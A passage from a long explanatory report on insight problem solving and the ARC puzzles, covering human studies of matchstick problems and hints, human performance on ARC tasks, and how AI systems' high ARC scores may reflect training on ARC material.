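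The results in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (Nasvytis and Fan, 2026) fit the predictions well. People solved 80.7% of problems that required changing a number made of loose chunks, but only 19.2% of those that required an unusual form of equation. Solve rates for operator problems and tight-chunk problems fell in between.

Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2006) tested whether the harder problems simply require a longer search, using matchstick problems that take two moves. They varied how much solvers had to change their view of the problem and how well ordinary rules of thumb worked. The required change of view strongly influenced solution rates, while the usefulness of the rules of thumb had very little effect. *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines* (Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg, 2021) cites evidence that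 people with more expertise in algebra can do worse on arithmetic problems that call for insight.

### From the first solution to a stored method

Nasvytis and Fan also studied how people come to reuse a discovery. They asked 189 people to think aloud while solving five matchstick problems, with up to four minutes for each. One group's problems all needed the same kind of change, while the other group's each needed a different kind. Participants learned whether their answers were right but never saw the solutions to problems they had failed to solve.

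Both groups started at an estimated accuracy of about 32%. By the fifth problem, the group with repeated problems had reached 75%, while the other group had stayed below 40%. The improvement therefore came mostly from meeting the same kind of solution again rather than from general practice with matchsticks.

After their first success, people in the repeated group solved 83.7% of the remaining problems, compared with 44.0% in the mixed group. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Someone in the repeated group who happened to get five easy problems was likely to succeed early and then had only easy problems left, while someone in the mixed group still had hard ones left. The rise from 32% to 75% is more reliable evidence because it includes people who never had an early success.

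The recordings also show how people's search changed. In both groups, people considered about two fewer possible moves on the first problem they solved than on earlier ones. After that, the number fell further only in the repeated group. People in that group also began to name the type of problem or say that it resembled an earlier one. Such remarks rose from 0.3% of what they said during their first success to 2.1% during later successes, and stayed near zero in the mixed group. The remarks were still rare, so people mostly reused the method without mentioning it.

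A person has to find the right kind of move on the first problem in such a series, but may only need to recognise it by the fifth. The two situations were hard to tell apart even from what people said. Nasvytis and Fan trained a program to guess, from a person's words on a given problem, whether that person had met the type before, and it did no better than chance.

### Hints that people don't know they used

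People's accounts of how they solved a problem may leave out what helped them, so asking them may not reveal what a score can't show. In an experiment that Maier published in 1931, two strings hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a string and swing it like a pendulum. When the experimenter brushed against a string, apparently by accident, and set it in motion, many people soon thought of this solution. Yet they rarely mentioned the moving string as a source of the idea, except when they had reached the solution in separate stages.

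Gick and Holyoak note that, in contrast to Maier's result, most people who used the fortress story said so. A story that people have just spent minutes memorising may be easier to recognise as the source of an idea than a brief movement at the edge of vision, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish the reason.

Later researchers controlled the hints more tightly. Edward Bowden showed people words so briefly that they might notice something had appeared but couldn't say what it was. Relevant words still helped them solve anagrams. *Where Does Eureka Come From?* (Ammalainen and Moroshkina, 2022) used pictures as unreportable hints instead. For LACDEN, a helpful picture would show a candle and a misleading one a dance, since the letters also contain that shorter word. Misleading pictures lowered the chance of a correct answer. Helpful ones didn't raise it, but they made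 the solutions feel sudden more often. An answer that seems to come from nowhere may therefore still have had an outside source.

People also reach correct answers to insight problems without any such feeling. Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson (2022), in *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving*, gave 101 people six matchstick problems and asked after each answer whether they had had an "Aha!" moment. Some were first told that they could turn a V into an X or an X into a V, which is the key to tight-chunk problems. On those problems, 96% of the answers this group gave without an "Aha!" were correct, compared with 56% of such answers from people who received no hint.

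Strickland and colleagues suggest that the hint let people work out the answer step by step, which seems likely because it told them almost exactly what to do. But people with the hint reported "Aha!" moments in 52% of their attempts overall, just as often as people without it. On the tight-chunk problems, their answers were about equally likely to be right with or without the feeling, perhaps because nearly all the answers were right. On the operator problems, which the hint didn't address, 88% of their answers with an "Aha!" were right, compared with about half of those without one.

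### Is insight a special process?

These findings bear on an old dispute about insight. The Gestalt psychologists and their successors hold that it depends on restructuring, a process distinct from step-by-step reasoning, while Weisberg and others hold that ordinary memory and search can explain it.

The best-known evidence for a special process comes from a 1987 study by Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe, who asked people to rate repeatedly how close they felt to a solution. The ratings climbed gradually before a correct answer on ordinary mathematics and logic problems, but on insight problems they jumped just before it. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, reports that Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed using this difference in experience to define insight.

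The ratings show that people can't feel an insight solution approaching, but not that the process behind it is different. Someone trying the keys on a large ring one by one is plainly searching, yet also has no sense of getting closer until the lock turns.

Dygert and Jarosz (2026), in *Navigating the Garden Path*, tested for restructuring without relying on feelings. They reasoned that if restructuring is a real process, people should also use it outside puzzles, so they used sentences that invite a wrong reading, such as "After the cook ate the soup went cold", which most readers first take to mean that the cook ate the soup. In a first experiment with 85 students, those who understood such sentences better also solved more anagrams and picture-word puzzles, even after the researchers controlled for how well the students understood ordinary sentences. In a second experiment, understanding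 the misleading sentences predicted success on anagrams beyond what working memory and fluid intelligence could explain, but it didn't predict success on problems that people solve by a fixed procedure.

This is good evidence that the two tasks share something the fluid intelligence tests didn't capture. It is less certain that they share restructuring. Dygert and Jarosz acknowledge that they didn't measure it directly, and people can solve an anagram by trying letter combinations in order.

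Some evidence for Weisberg's side comes from observing people as they solve problems. Ammalainen and Moroshkina review a think-aloud study in which people very rarely restructured a problem immediately, and more often changed their view of it deliberately and in steps. Eye-tracking studies likewise found that solvers picked up the crucial information gradually. In another study, restructuring was sometimes gradual and sometimes sudden, and only the sudden kind came with an "Aha!" experience. On this evidence, people can restructure a problem without having that experience.

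The impasse is not a reliable sign either. In the traditional account, the solver gets stuck, restructures the problem and then sees the answer. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg conclude that an impasse is common but not necessary. It occurs often in classical problems, which tend to have misleading features, and much less often in word puzzles where the solver looks for a word that goes with three others. The methods may explain part of this difference, because most studies that found no impasse relied on what people said, while eye tracking and measurements of brain activity detected impasses more often. Shupe describes a middle position held by Hans Stuyck and colleagues, who argue that solvers get completely stuck less often than psychologists had believed but may still feel a subtler conflict before insight.

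The two sides have also moved closer together. In Weisberg's later theory, a solver first tries methods from memory, then uses rules of thumb to learn more about the problem, and may consciously restructure it using what they find. Unconscious restructuring occurs only if this leads to an impasse. Öllinger and von Müller (2017), in *Search and Coherence-Building in Intuition and Insight Problem Solving*, start from the opposing view and reach a similar sequence, in which restructuring follows repeated failure of an ordinary search. This sequence resembles the combination of knowledge and search that many researchers now favour as an explanation of the nine-dot problem.

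Which side is right matters less for interpreting puzzle scores than for psychology, because a solver who builds a new method by patient search is using fluid reasoning as much as one who finds it through sudden insight. The choice of puzzle also doesn't guarantee that a solver will take either route. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg stress that insight is a property of solutions rather than problems, because people can also solve by analysis any problem that they can solve by insight.

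## ARC puzzles given to people: do they measure fluid intelligence in humans?

In the matchstick experiments, people became familiar with a new kind of problem within five tries. ARC's designers try to prevent this by giving every task a different rule, so that people have to work out each one. If this works, people with higher fluid intelligence should solve more ARC tasks. Psychologists have a standard way to test this, and studies of people solving ARC puzzles add evidence about how they find the rules.

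### What a correlation can establish

The standard check is to give the same people the new test and an established one, and see whether those who do well on one also do well on the other. The established test is often Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing last pattern in a three-by-three array. *Bringing Back Rule Induction to Fluid Intelligence Research?* (2026) applies this check to ARC by correlating people's ARC scores with their scores on established fluid-intelligence tests. It also correlates ARC scores with figural originality, meaning how unusual people's ideas are when they work with shapes.

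A correlation between two tests doesn't show what they have in common. People might do well on both ARC and Raven's because they reason well, notice visual detail, or try hard. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes a fuller procedure in which researchers first set out how an ability should relate to other abilities, then check whether the scores fit. A reasoning test should correlate with tests of working memory, for example, but not with tests of emotional intelligence. A correlation between ARC scores and originality would be harder to interpret. It could mean that ARC measures something besides reasoning, but people also have to think up possible rules before they can check them, and originality may help with that.

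The size of a correlation also depends on how precisely each test measures people, which psychologists call its reliability and express on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation they can expect to observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose ARC ability and fluid intelligence correlate at 0.8, but a short ARC test has a reliability of 0.5 and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. Scores on the two tests would then correlate at about 0.54, and a researcher who ignored reliability could wrongly conclude that ARC mostly measures something other than fluid intelligence.

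Even a strong correlation between ARC and Raven's scores would not be enough to show that ARC measures fluid intelligence, because both tests use shapes. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite researchers who divide reasoning tasks into verbal, numerical and figural ones and argue that a good measure of fluid intelligence needs all three. They also cite advice against using Raven's alone to estimate general intelligence. To show that ARC measures more than reasoning about shapes, its scores would also need to predict how well people reason with words and numbers.

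### How many puzzles people solve

Three research teams have studied in some detail how people do on ARC tasks. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) was the first such study, and each person in it tried ten tasks. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) covered all 800 public tasks by giving five to each person in a much larger group. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) gave each person up to 75 tasks, a set called CogARC. All three teams allowed three attempts at each task and told people after each attempt whether they were right.

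| Study | Tasks | People | Average solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 40 training tasks with small output grids | 95 online workers | 83.8% |
| LeGris and colleagues | All 400 training tasks | 783 online workers | 76.2% |
| LeGris and colleagues | All 400 public evaluation tasks | 946 online workers | 64.2% |
| Ahn and colleagues | 75 selected training tasks | 40 people recruited at a university | 89.5% |
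| Ahn and colleagues | The same 75 tasks | 220 online workers | 80.1% |

The choice of tasks explains part of the spread. LeGris and colleagues used the same procedure for the training and evaluation sets, yet people scored 12 percentage points lower on the evaluation tasks. The reason is unclear. Evaluation tasks have larger output grids on average, but people did no worse on the evaluation tasks with larger grids than on those with smaller ones.

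People's scores also depend on how many attempts they are allowed. LeGris and colleagues found that people solved 59.9% of the training tasks at the first attempt, 72.6% within two and 76.2% within three. The figures for the evaluation tasks were 47.8%, 60.2% and 64.2%. ARC now allows two attempts, so the two-attempt figures are the fairer comparison with a model's score.

Scores also depend on who takes part and under what conditions. Ahn and colleagues supervised their university group over video and paid each person $30, while the online workers received $5 plus a small bonus for each correct answer. The university group solved more tasks overall, but on the median task it did slightly worse at the first attempt (69.4% against 73.9%). Its lead may therefore come more from persisting after a mistake than from grasping the rules faster.

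Dropouts also make the human average uncertain. In the H-ARC study, 242 of the 946 people assigned evaluation tasks left before finishing. The average is 55.9% if we assume they would have failed every task they skipped, and 68.9% if we assume they would have solved them all. Ahn and colleagues excluded online workers who solved ten tasks or fewer, which raises the average.

These figures are well below some common descriptions of human performance. Vahdati and colleagues write that humans solve ARC tasks "with near-perfect accuracy". That isn't true of the average participant, though it is roughly true of people collectively. In the H-ARC study, about ten people tried each of the 800 tasks, and 790 of the tasks were solved by at least one person. Similarly, *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average time for an ARC-AGI-1 task at about 30 seconds, but Johnson and colleagues' participants took 36 seconds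 just to make their first move and about three minutes to complete a task.

The same confusion affects published human baselines. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 98% that ARC Prize listed for humans on ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score. ARC Prize listed 100% for ARC-AGI-2, but the designers had kept only tasks that at least two testers solved. The average tester scored about 53% according to the post, and about 60% according to heise online's *New AGI test overwhelms AI models*. A model that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 would therefore be far below the listed human baseline but above the average tester.

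*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a clearer comparison. Researchers would test a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education under the same conditions as the AI system, then report the share of adults the system outperforms. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a larger set of human results, which ARC Prize collected from 458 people playing its interactive games.

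### How people find and revise rules

The best behavioural evidence that ARC tests reasoning in people is that they find tasks with more complex rules harder. Ahn and colleagues had three raters judge the complexity of each rule, and these ratings correlated with difficulty for online workers (0.61). The workers also studied the harder tasks for longer before they started to draw. The size of the test grid, the number of colours and the number of cells to change had no clear relation to difficulty. Those features should have mattered if people had failed mainly because drawing the answer was tedious.

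People's drawings also show that they think in terms of objects. One of Johnson and colleagues' tasks requires the solver to line up a red and a yellow shape with a blue one. Participants reached the answer in different ways, but many produced the same intermediate grids because they placed one whole shape at a time. Even their wrong answers usually had the right shapes and colours, with only part of the alignment wrong. Programs from an ARC competition, by contrast, stretched the shapes or wrapped them around the edge of the grid.

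Some wrong answers come from a reasonable but unintended rule. In a task about completing a rotating pattern, Ahn and colleagues found that 54 people drew the correct grid on the first attempt, while 71 drew one of three wrong grids. Random guessing or carelessness would have produced a much wider variety of wrong grids. A few people cleared their work partway through and then drew the same wrong grid as others, much as people stuck on the nine-dot problem go back to drawing lines inside the square.

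Other errors are less informative about reasoning. About a tenth of the wrong answers that LeGris and colleagues collected were copies of a grid already on the screen, and the people who submitted them may have given up.

A second attempt raised the number of solved tasks by 21% on the training set and 26% on the evaluation set, even though people learned only that their first answer was wrong. LeGris and colleagues take this as a sign that people can revise their ideas with very little feedback. But some of the gain must come from correcting slips, such as a single miscoloured cell, which requires no new rule. Written explanations help to separate these cases, and both Johnson's and LeGris's teams asked participants for them. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) uses such human-written rules in a comparison with AI models.

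The explanations also show people drawing on what they already know. Johnson and colleagues' participants described shapes as a "tail", a "flower" or a piece from the video game Tetris. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that no prior knowledge or learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1. Johnson and colleagues suggest that existing concepts beyond core knowledge may partly explain people's speed and flexibility. Seeing a coloured cell as a tail, for example, may make the right rule easier to think of.

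If people solved ARC tasks mainly by building up a stock of methods, they should improve with practice. But Ahn and colleagues found that over as many as 75 tasks, in random order, people started drawing sooner and became slightly less accurate. This supports Chollet's expectation that practice wouldn't raise people's scores, although tiredness over a two-hour session could have hidden a small gain. The researchers had also chosen tasks whose rules overlapped as little as possible. People who repeatedly met the same kind of matchstick problem did improve a great deal, so the ARC result is weak evidence of how someone would do after practising on thousands of grid puzzles, many with similar rules.

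The behavioural evidence makes it likely that ARC draws on fluid reasoning in people who are new to it. The evidence is less informative about how well scores rank people against each other, especially when each person has tried only five tasks. Effort also affects scores. LeGris and colleagues describe their averages as what a paid internet worker will typically achieve at a given rate of pay, not as a universal measure of human ability.

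### From people to machines

Chollet uses chess as an example of a skill that is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. The same may be true of other tests. Psychologists sometimes ask people to repeat a string of digits backwards, and those who can repeat long strings tend to do better on reasoning tests. A one-line program can reverse a string of any length, but that isn't evidence that it can reason.

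Something similar could happen with ARC. Most adults have much the same basic knowledge of objects and numbers and almost no practice with the puzzles, so differences in knowledge or practice probably don't explain why one person does better than another. A model may have different knowledge and far more practice.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each step of an argument doesn't guarantee the conclusion if something changes between the steps. Suppose one study shows that ARC scores track fluid intelligence in people, and another shows that a model scores 90%. Even if both are sound, a further study has to connect the finding about people to the finding about the model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise argues that validating a test on humans can't settle whether its items measure the same property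 in machines.

More puzzles of the same kind may not show which ability ARC measures. Reynolds points out that two descriptions of an ability can fit every item in a test and differ only outside it. A perfect ARC score could mean that someone works out unfamiliar rules, or that they recognise the kinds of rule that people put in grid puzzles. These two explanations lead to different predictions about a problem that has nothing to do with grids.

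Abilities may also correlate differently in machines than in people. People who reason well usually have good working memory, but Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that a language model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. A model with a high ARC score may therefore lack other strengths that a person with the same score would probably have. Psychologists face a related problem with young children, and *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends studying AI with methods borrowed from research on children and animals.

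A model with a high score may still have fluid reasoning. People use prior knowledge on ARC too, so models may differ from them only in degree. Chollet has also made a more modest claim, quoted by Simon Willison, that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows a system has some fluid intelligence but gives little indication of how much. That claim doesn't depend on a correlation among people, but it still requires the puzzles to be new to the system.

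A defender of the scores can also reply that how a system reaches an answer doesn't matter. Burnell and colleagues define abilities by what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. Their definition doesn't penalise a machine for reasoning differently from a person, and someone who only needs grid puzzles solved has no reason to care about the method.

But people who call a high score evidence of fluid intelligence expect success on other unfamiliar problems, and whether that expectation is justified depends partly on how the system solved the puzzles. Burnell and colleagues recommend using tasks that developers have kept private, because a system that has already seen the solutions or strategies for particular items may do well on them without being generally intelligent. They also recommend testing each ability in several formats, since the quirks of a single format can inflate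 a score. So even an evaluator who cares only about outcomes needs to know what the system has seen and to test it on more than one kind of puzzle.

Freiesleben proposes checking the correlations again with AI models as the test takers. This is easier than with people, because researchers can run the same model on any number of tests. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on two tests could rise together even if the tests measured unrelated abilities. Researchers would get clearer evidence by training one copy of a model on many more grid puzzles, leaving another copy as it was, and giving both a range of unfamiliar problems in other formats. If the extra training raised only the grid scores, those scores would be a poor guide to the model's general ability to work out new rules.

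## High scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and what the models had already seen

Most people who take part in ARC studies have never seen such a puzzle, but some of the AI systems with high scores trained on ARC's public puzzles, and some on millions of examples made to resemble them. Whether this undermines a score depends on what the system had seen and how far that could have supplied the answers.

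### How the scores rose

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), put the best results at 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7% on unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

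Chollet said the model could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could, and he called its performance “a genuine breakthrough”. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* quotes that phrase, then asks whether such scores show humanlike abstract reasoning. ARC Prize disclosed in its announcement that OpenAI had trained the model on ARC-AGI-1's public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so the announcement did not establish how much the training had helped.

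The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored lower. The table shows its results and some later ones, taken from ARC Prize's test of the released o3, its review of the year (ARC Prize, 2025) and the running list in its *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% or less |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
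| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Ten entries listed between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, perhaps because they all fail the same puzzle. Some new models still score far below 100%. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

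ARC Prize also runs a contest in which entrants cannot use a company's large model over the internet. Each system has at most twelve hours on a computer with four modest graphics processors to work through 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*). The best score in 2025 was 24.03%. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen reached 91.25%, and three other teams passed the contest's 85% target (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

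### How the contest systems work

The 2025 winner was NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers who used a small language model with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Nguyen and Trinh describe the released version of their system, which prepares before the contest and then trains again on every puzzle it meets:

1. The team had a language model write new puzzles, along with code to produce them. They trained their own model on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic.
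2. When the system reaches a hidden task, it makes 128 altered copies of the worked examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them. It trains a small add-on to the model on these copies.
3. It presents the test grid in 16 altered versions and collects the answers that the model considers likely enough for each.
4. It turns the answers back to the original orientation and colours, checks how probable each looks in eight further versions, and submits the best two.

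The second step is test-time training. This is fair because the system learns only from the worked examples, which a human test taker also sees. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same restriction in another family of ARC systems, which train on the worked examples of evaluation tasks but never on the test grids. In a small check by Nguyen and Trinh, test-time training raised the number of synthetic tasks NVARC's model solved from 2 to 6 out of 30, and the number of public ARC-AGI-2 test grids it solved from 2 to 3 out of 18.

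Other systems use a refinement loop, in which a program improves a candidate solution step by step in response to feedback. The company Poetiq built one as a harness, which is software around an existing model. According to The Decoder, the harness has the model write code for a puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and fixes errors, then combines several independent runs. With Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Imbue (2026) used a loop that evolves code to raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 88.1% to 95.1%.

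A refinement loop can check a program against the worked examples but not against the hidden answer. Nguyen and Trinh point out that a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the test grid, which can happen if it implements an unintended rule.

Faisal credits the contest's 2026 gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. Better models and better use of the hardware probably mattered too. Nguyen and Trinh, who entered but did not win, raised the score of the open model Qwen3.8-27B from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how they ran it within the time limit. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the same model with no time limit, so most of the gain came from getting the model to finish in time. Their best entry used a larger open model with a tool for checking programs and scored 56.67%.

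### Three kinds of exposure

A model may have seen the test puzzles and could then recall the answers. It may have trained on ARC's public puzzles, which can teach it the usual rules but not the hidden answers. Or it may be familiar with the format from large numbers of similar puzzles, which can have the same effect on a larger scale.

ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) calls one "semi-private" because outside companies may have been exposed to its tasks. ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to a company's servers to test its commercial model. The other set is private, and no outside party has had access to it. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for commercial models' official scores and the private set for the final ranking in its contest.

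Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, acknowledge some risk that semi-private tasks have leaked but report no case of it. Chen's result also makes a leak less likely to be the main explanation for the commercial scores. The system scored above 90% on puzzles that no outsider had seen, so a score that high is possible without leaked answers.

Scores on the public evaluation set deserve more suspicion because anyone can download its puzzles and solutions. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports 87.8% on this set with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lists possible exposure to the puzzles during the model's original training as a limitation of its own result and of every other result in its comparison, including Imbue's 95.1%.

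Evidence of the other kinds of exposure varies between systems. For comparison, the table includes CompressARC, a tiny network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve.

| System | Hidden test puzzles | Public ARC puzzles | Many similar puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | No reported leak | Yes, the training set | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | No reported leak | Very likely, judging by its reasoning | Unknown |
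| GPT-5.2 | No reported leak | Suspected, because its score fell when the symbols changed | Unknown |
| NVARC | No | Yes, including new versions of training puzzles | Yes, 3.26 million samples |
| Nguyen and Trinh's version of NVARC | No | Yes, including evaluation puzzles with their answers | Yes, from NVARC and their own generators |
| CompressARC | No | Only the puzzle it is solving | No |

ARC Prize lists scores for GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 but doesn't say what ARC material they trained on. The best-documented systems are therefore not the highest-scoring ones.

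### The model that used ARC's colour code

The strongest evidence about a commercial model's exposure to ARC came from ARC Prize's own tests. ARC's data files store each colour as a digit from 0 to 9, and a language model normally receives a grid as rows of these digits. ARC Prize's test software doesn't identify the puzzles as ARC or the digits as colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, used the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6 in its reasoning: “Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid.”

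The model could not have learned this from the prompt. Even a solver that knew ARC's ten colours, but not which digit stood for which, would have only a 1 in 90 chance of guessing two particular pairings correctly. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material, enough for the model to recognise the format from the arrangement of digits alone.

They regard this as a sign of a new kind of overfitting, which they call "knowledge-dependent". In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones, so a hidden test exposes the problem. In the new kind, a model learns so much about a type of puzzle that it also does well on the hidden test, because the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones. The weakness would show up only on a different type of problem. ARC has kept its test set secret from the start,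 which protects it against memorised answers but not against knowledge-dependent overfitting.

ARC Prize said it believed this was happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but could not tell whether developers had done it deliberately or how much the exposure raised scores. The model's use of the colour code doesn't show how much, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal the rule in a particular puzzle. The model had probably seen ARC material, but it may still have had to work out the answers. It could also have picked up the code from articles or software about ARC without training on many of the puzzles.

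In the same analysis, Chollet and colleagues say that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" and can handle tasks some distance from what they know. But they think this ability depends on the model having broad knowledge of the subject. In their view, AI can reliably automate work where a model has enough of this knowledge and its answers can be checked, and ARC puzzles now meet both conditions. They say knowledge doesn't limit human reasoning in the same way.

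That contrast is probably too sharp. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, few people solved the radiation problem without the fortress story, so people can also rely heavily on what they already know to solve unfamiliar problems. People and models differ more clearly in how much they practice, since nobody prepares for an ARC test by working through a hundred thousand puzzles.

### Changing the symbols

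Claas Beger and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tried to detect such practice from the outside. In a preliminary experiment in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence*, they replaced each digit in the public evaluation puzzles with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. The grids and rules stayed the same. The researchers gave both versions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort and ran each test twice.

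| Puzzles | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.47% | 13.47% |

The score fell in every comparison. Averaged over the two runs, GPT-5.2 kept about 82% of its ARC-AGI-1 score and 66% of its ARC-AGI-2 score. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model too closely to the digits, and that its usual score overstates how well it handles such puzzles in general. They add that the model may have used shortcuts based on the digits' numerical values, which are supposed to mean nothing.

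Practice with ARC could plausibly explain the drop, but a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle might also do worse with the symbols than with digits. Language models read text in small chunks and may divide a row of punctuation marks less regularly than a row of digits, which would make the grid harder to read. Punctuation marks also have other uses, especially in computer code.

Researchers could separate these explanations by shuffling which colour each digit stands for. This would change the familiar code but keep the characters as easy to read. If the score fell as much as it did with the symbols, practice with the standard code would be the better explanation. If the score barely changed, the difficulty would more likely be in reading unusual characters. NVARC's model should perform well after this change, because its training includes recoloured puzzles.

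The experiment tested one model at one level of effort, and that model scored far below the leaders of November 2026, so it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2's score would drop. The drop also doesn't measure the full effect of exposure, since a model can still use familiar rules after the symbols change.

### Known rules in new combinations

A model could solve the hidden puzzles by prior matching even if it had never seen them. If training has taught it every rule that puzzle designers tend to use, it may only need to recognise which ones apply. Vakde says in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Vakde trained a small model from scratch on the training puzzles and the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, and it solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set.

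Even a program that relies on rules written by people can solve some of the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a system with no neural network that uses built-in pattern matchers to guide a search for programs that fit the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, at about $0.000035 per task. Much of the relevant knowledge came from the designers, as with Evans's program for geometric analogies.

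But knowing the parts is not the same as knowing the answer. Nguyen and Trinh's first puzzle generator shows how quickly combinations multiply. Each rule selects an object, transforms its shape and draws the result. With 50 ways to select, 48 ways to transform, 27 ways to draw and 2 definitions of when cells are connected, the generator can express

50 × 48 × 27 × 2 = 129,600 rules.

A solver that had learned all 127 parts would still have to find the right combination from a few examples. Finding it counts as fluid reasoning, even though every part is familiar, unless the solver already knows that combination.

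A defender of the matching explanation can answer that a computer could easily test all 129,600 combinations against the examples by brute-force search, though Chollet and colleagues don't count that as progress. A model trained on millions of puzzles might also recognise a frequent combination as a single pattern, as an experienced chess player recognises a common opening. One model solved an ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of written reasoning, roughly a short paragraph, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task. Recognising the pattern could explain the short solution, but the task may simply have been easy for the model.

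ARC-AGI-2 makes recognition harder. Its designers wanted puzzles in which several rules interact, later steps depend on earlier ones, and a cue in the grid determines when a rule applies. Some puzzles also give a symbol a meaning specific to the task, which a solver has to work out from the examples. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same grids, colours and digits, so familiarity with the format is not enough to solve such puzzles. Later models must have gained something beyond that familiarity, which could be better reasoning, practice with more complex rules, or both.

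Nguyen and Trinh's training experiments give some direct evidence about the effect of practice. They started with NVARC's model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set. Further training on public ARC puzzles raised the average to 31.72%, but training on those puzzles together with 95,993 synthetic ones produced a model that scored 28.61%. The synthetic puzzles covered 12,000 rules, and the researchers had checked that each behaved differently from the others. No model they trained on the synthetic puzzles did better on the hidden tasks than the one trained only on the public ones.

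This result counts against the idea that more grid puzzles always mean a higher score. It is less clear evidence against matching, because the synthetic puzzles differed from ARC's. Every synthetic input used six colours and had a colour key on its border, and 83.5% of the outputs were smaller than their inputs, compared with about a quarter in ARC-AGI-2. If practice helps only when it closely resembles the test, the matching explanation would predict this result. But NVARC's model had already trained on more than 100,000 puzzles, so it may have had little left to gain from any kind of practice.

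CompressARC provides the clearest evidence that a system can solve some ARC puzzles without practising on others. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. It could not have recalled a rule from an earlier puzzle because it had seen none, although its designers built some assumptions about grids into the network. Its success shows that a puzzle's worked examples can contain enough information to find the rule, but it doesn't show that a heavily trained model finds rules in the same way.

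Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system gets less credit for skill that took millions of practice puzzles to acquire, so researchers can account for exposure without dismissing the scores altogether. NVARC, which scored 24%, and CompressARC, which scored 4%, could therefore be closer in ability than their scores are, or CompressARC, the smaller system, could even rank higher. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much of each solution came from practice.

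## Correct answers without the intended rule: the ConceptARC and PotARCin studies

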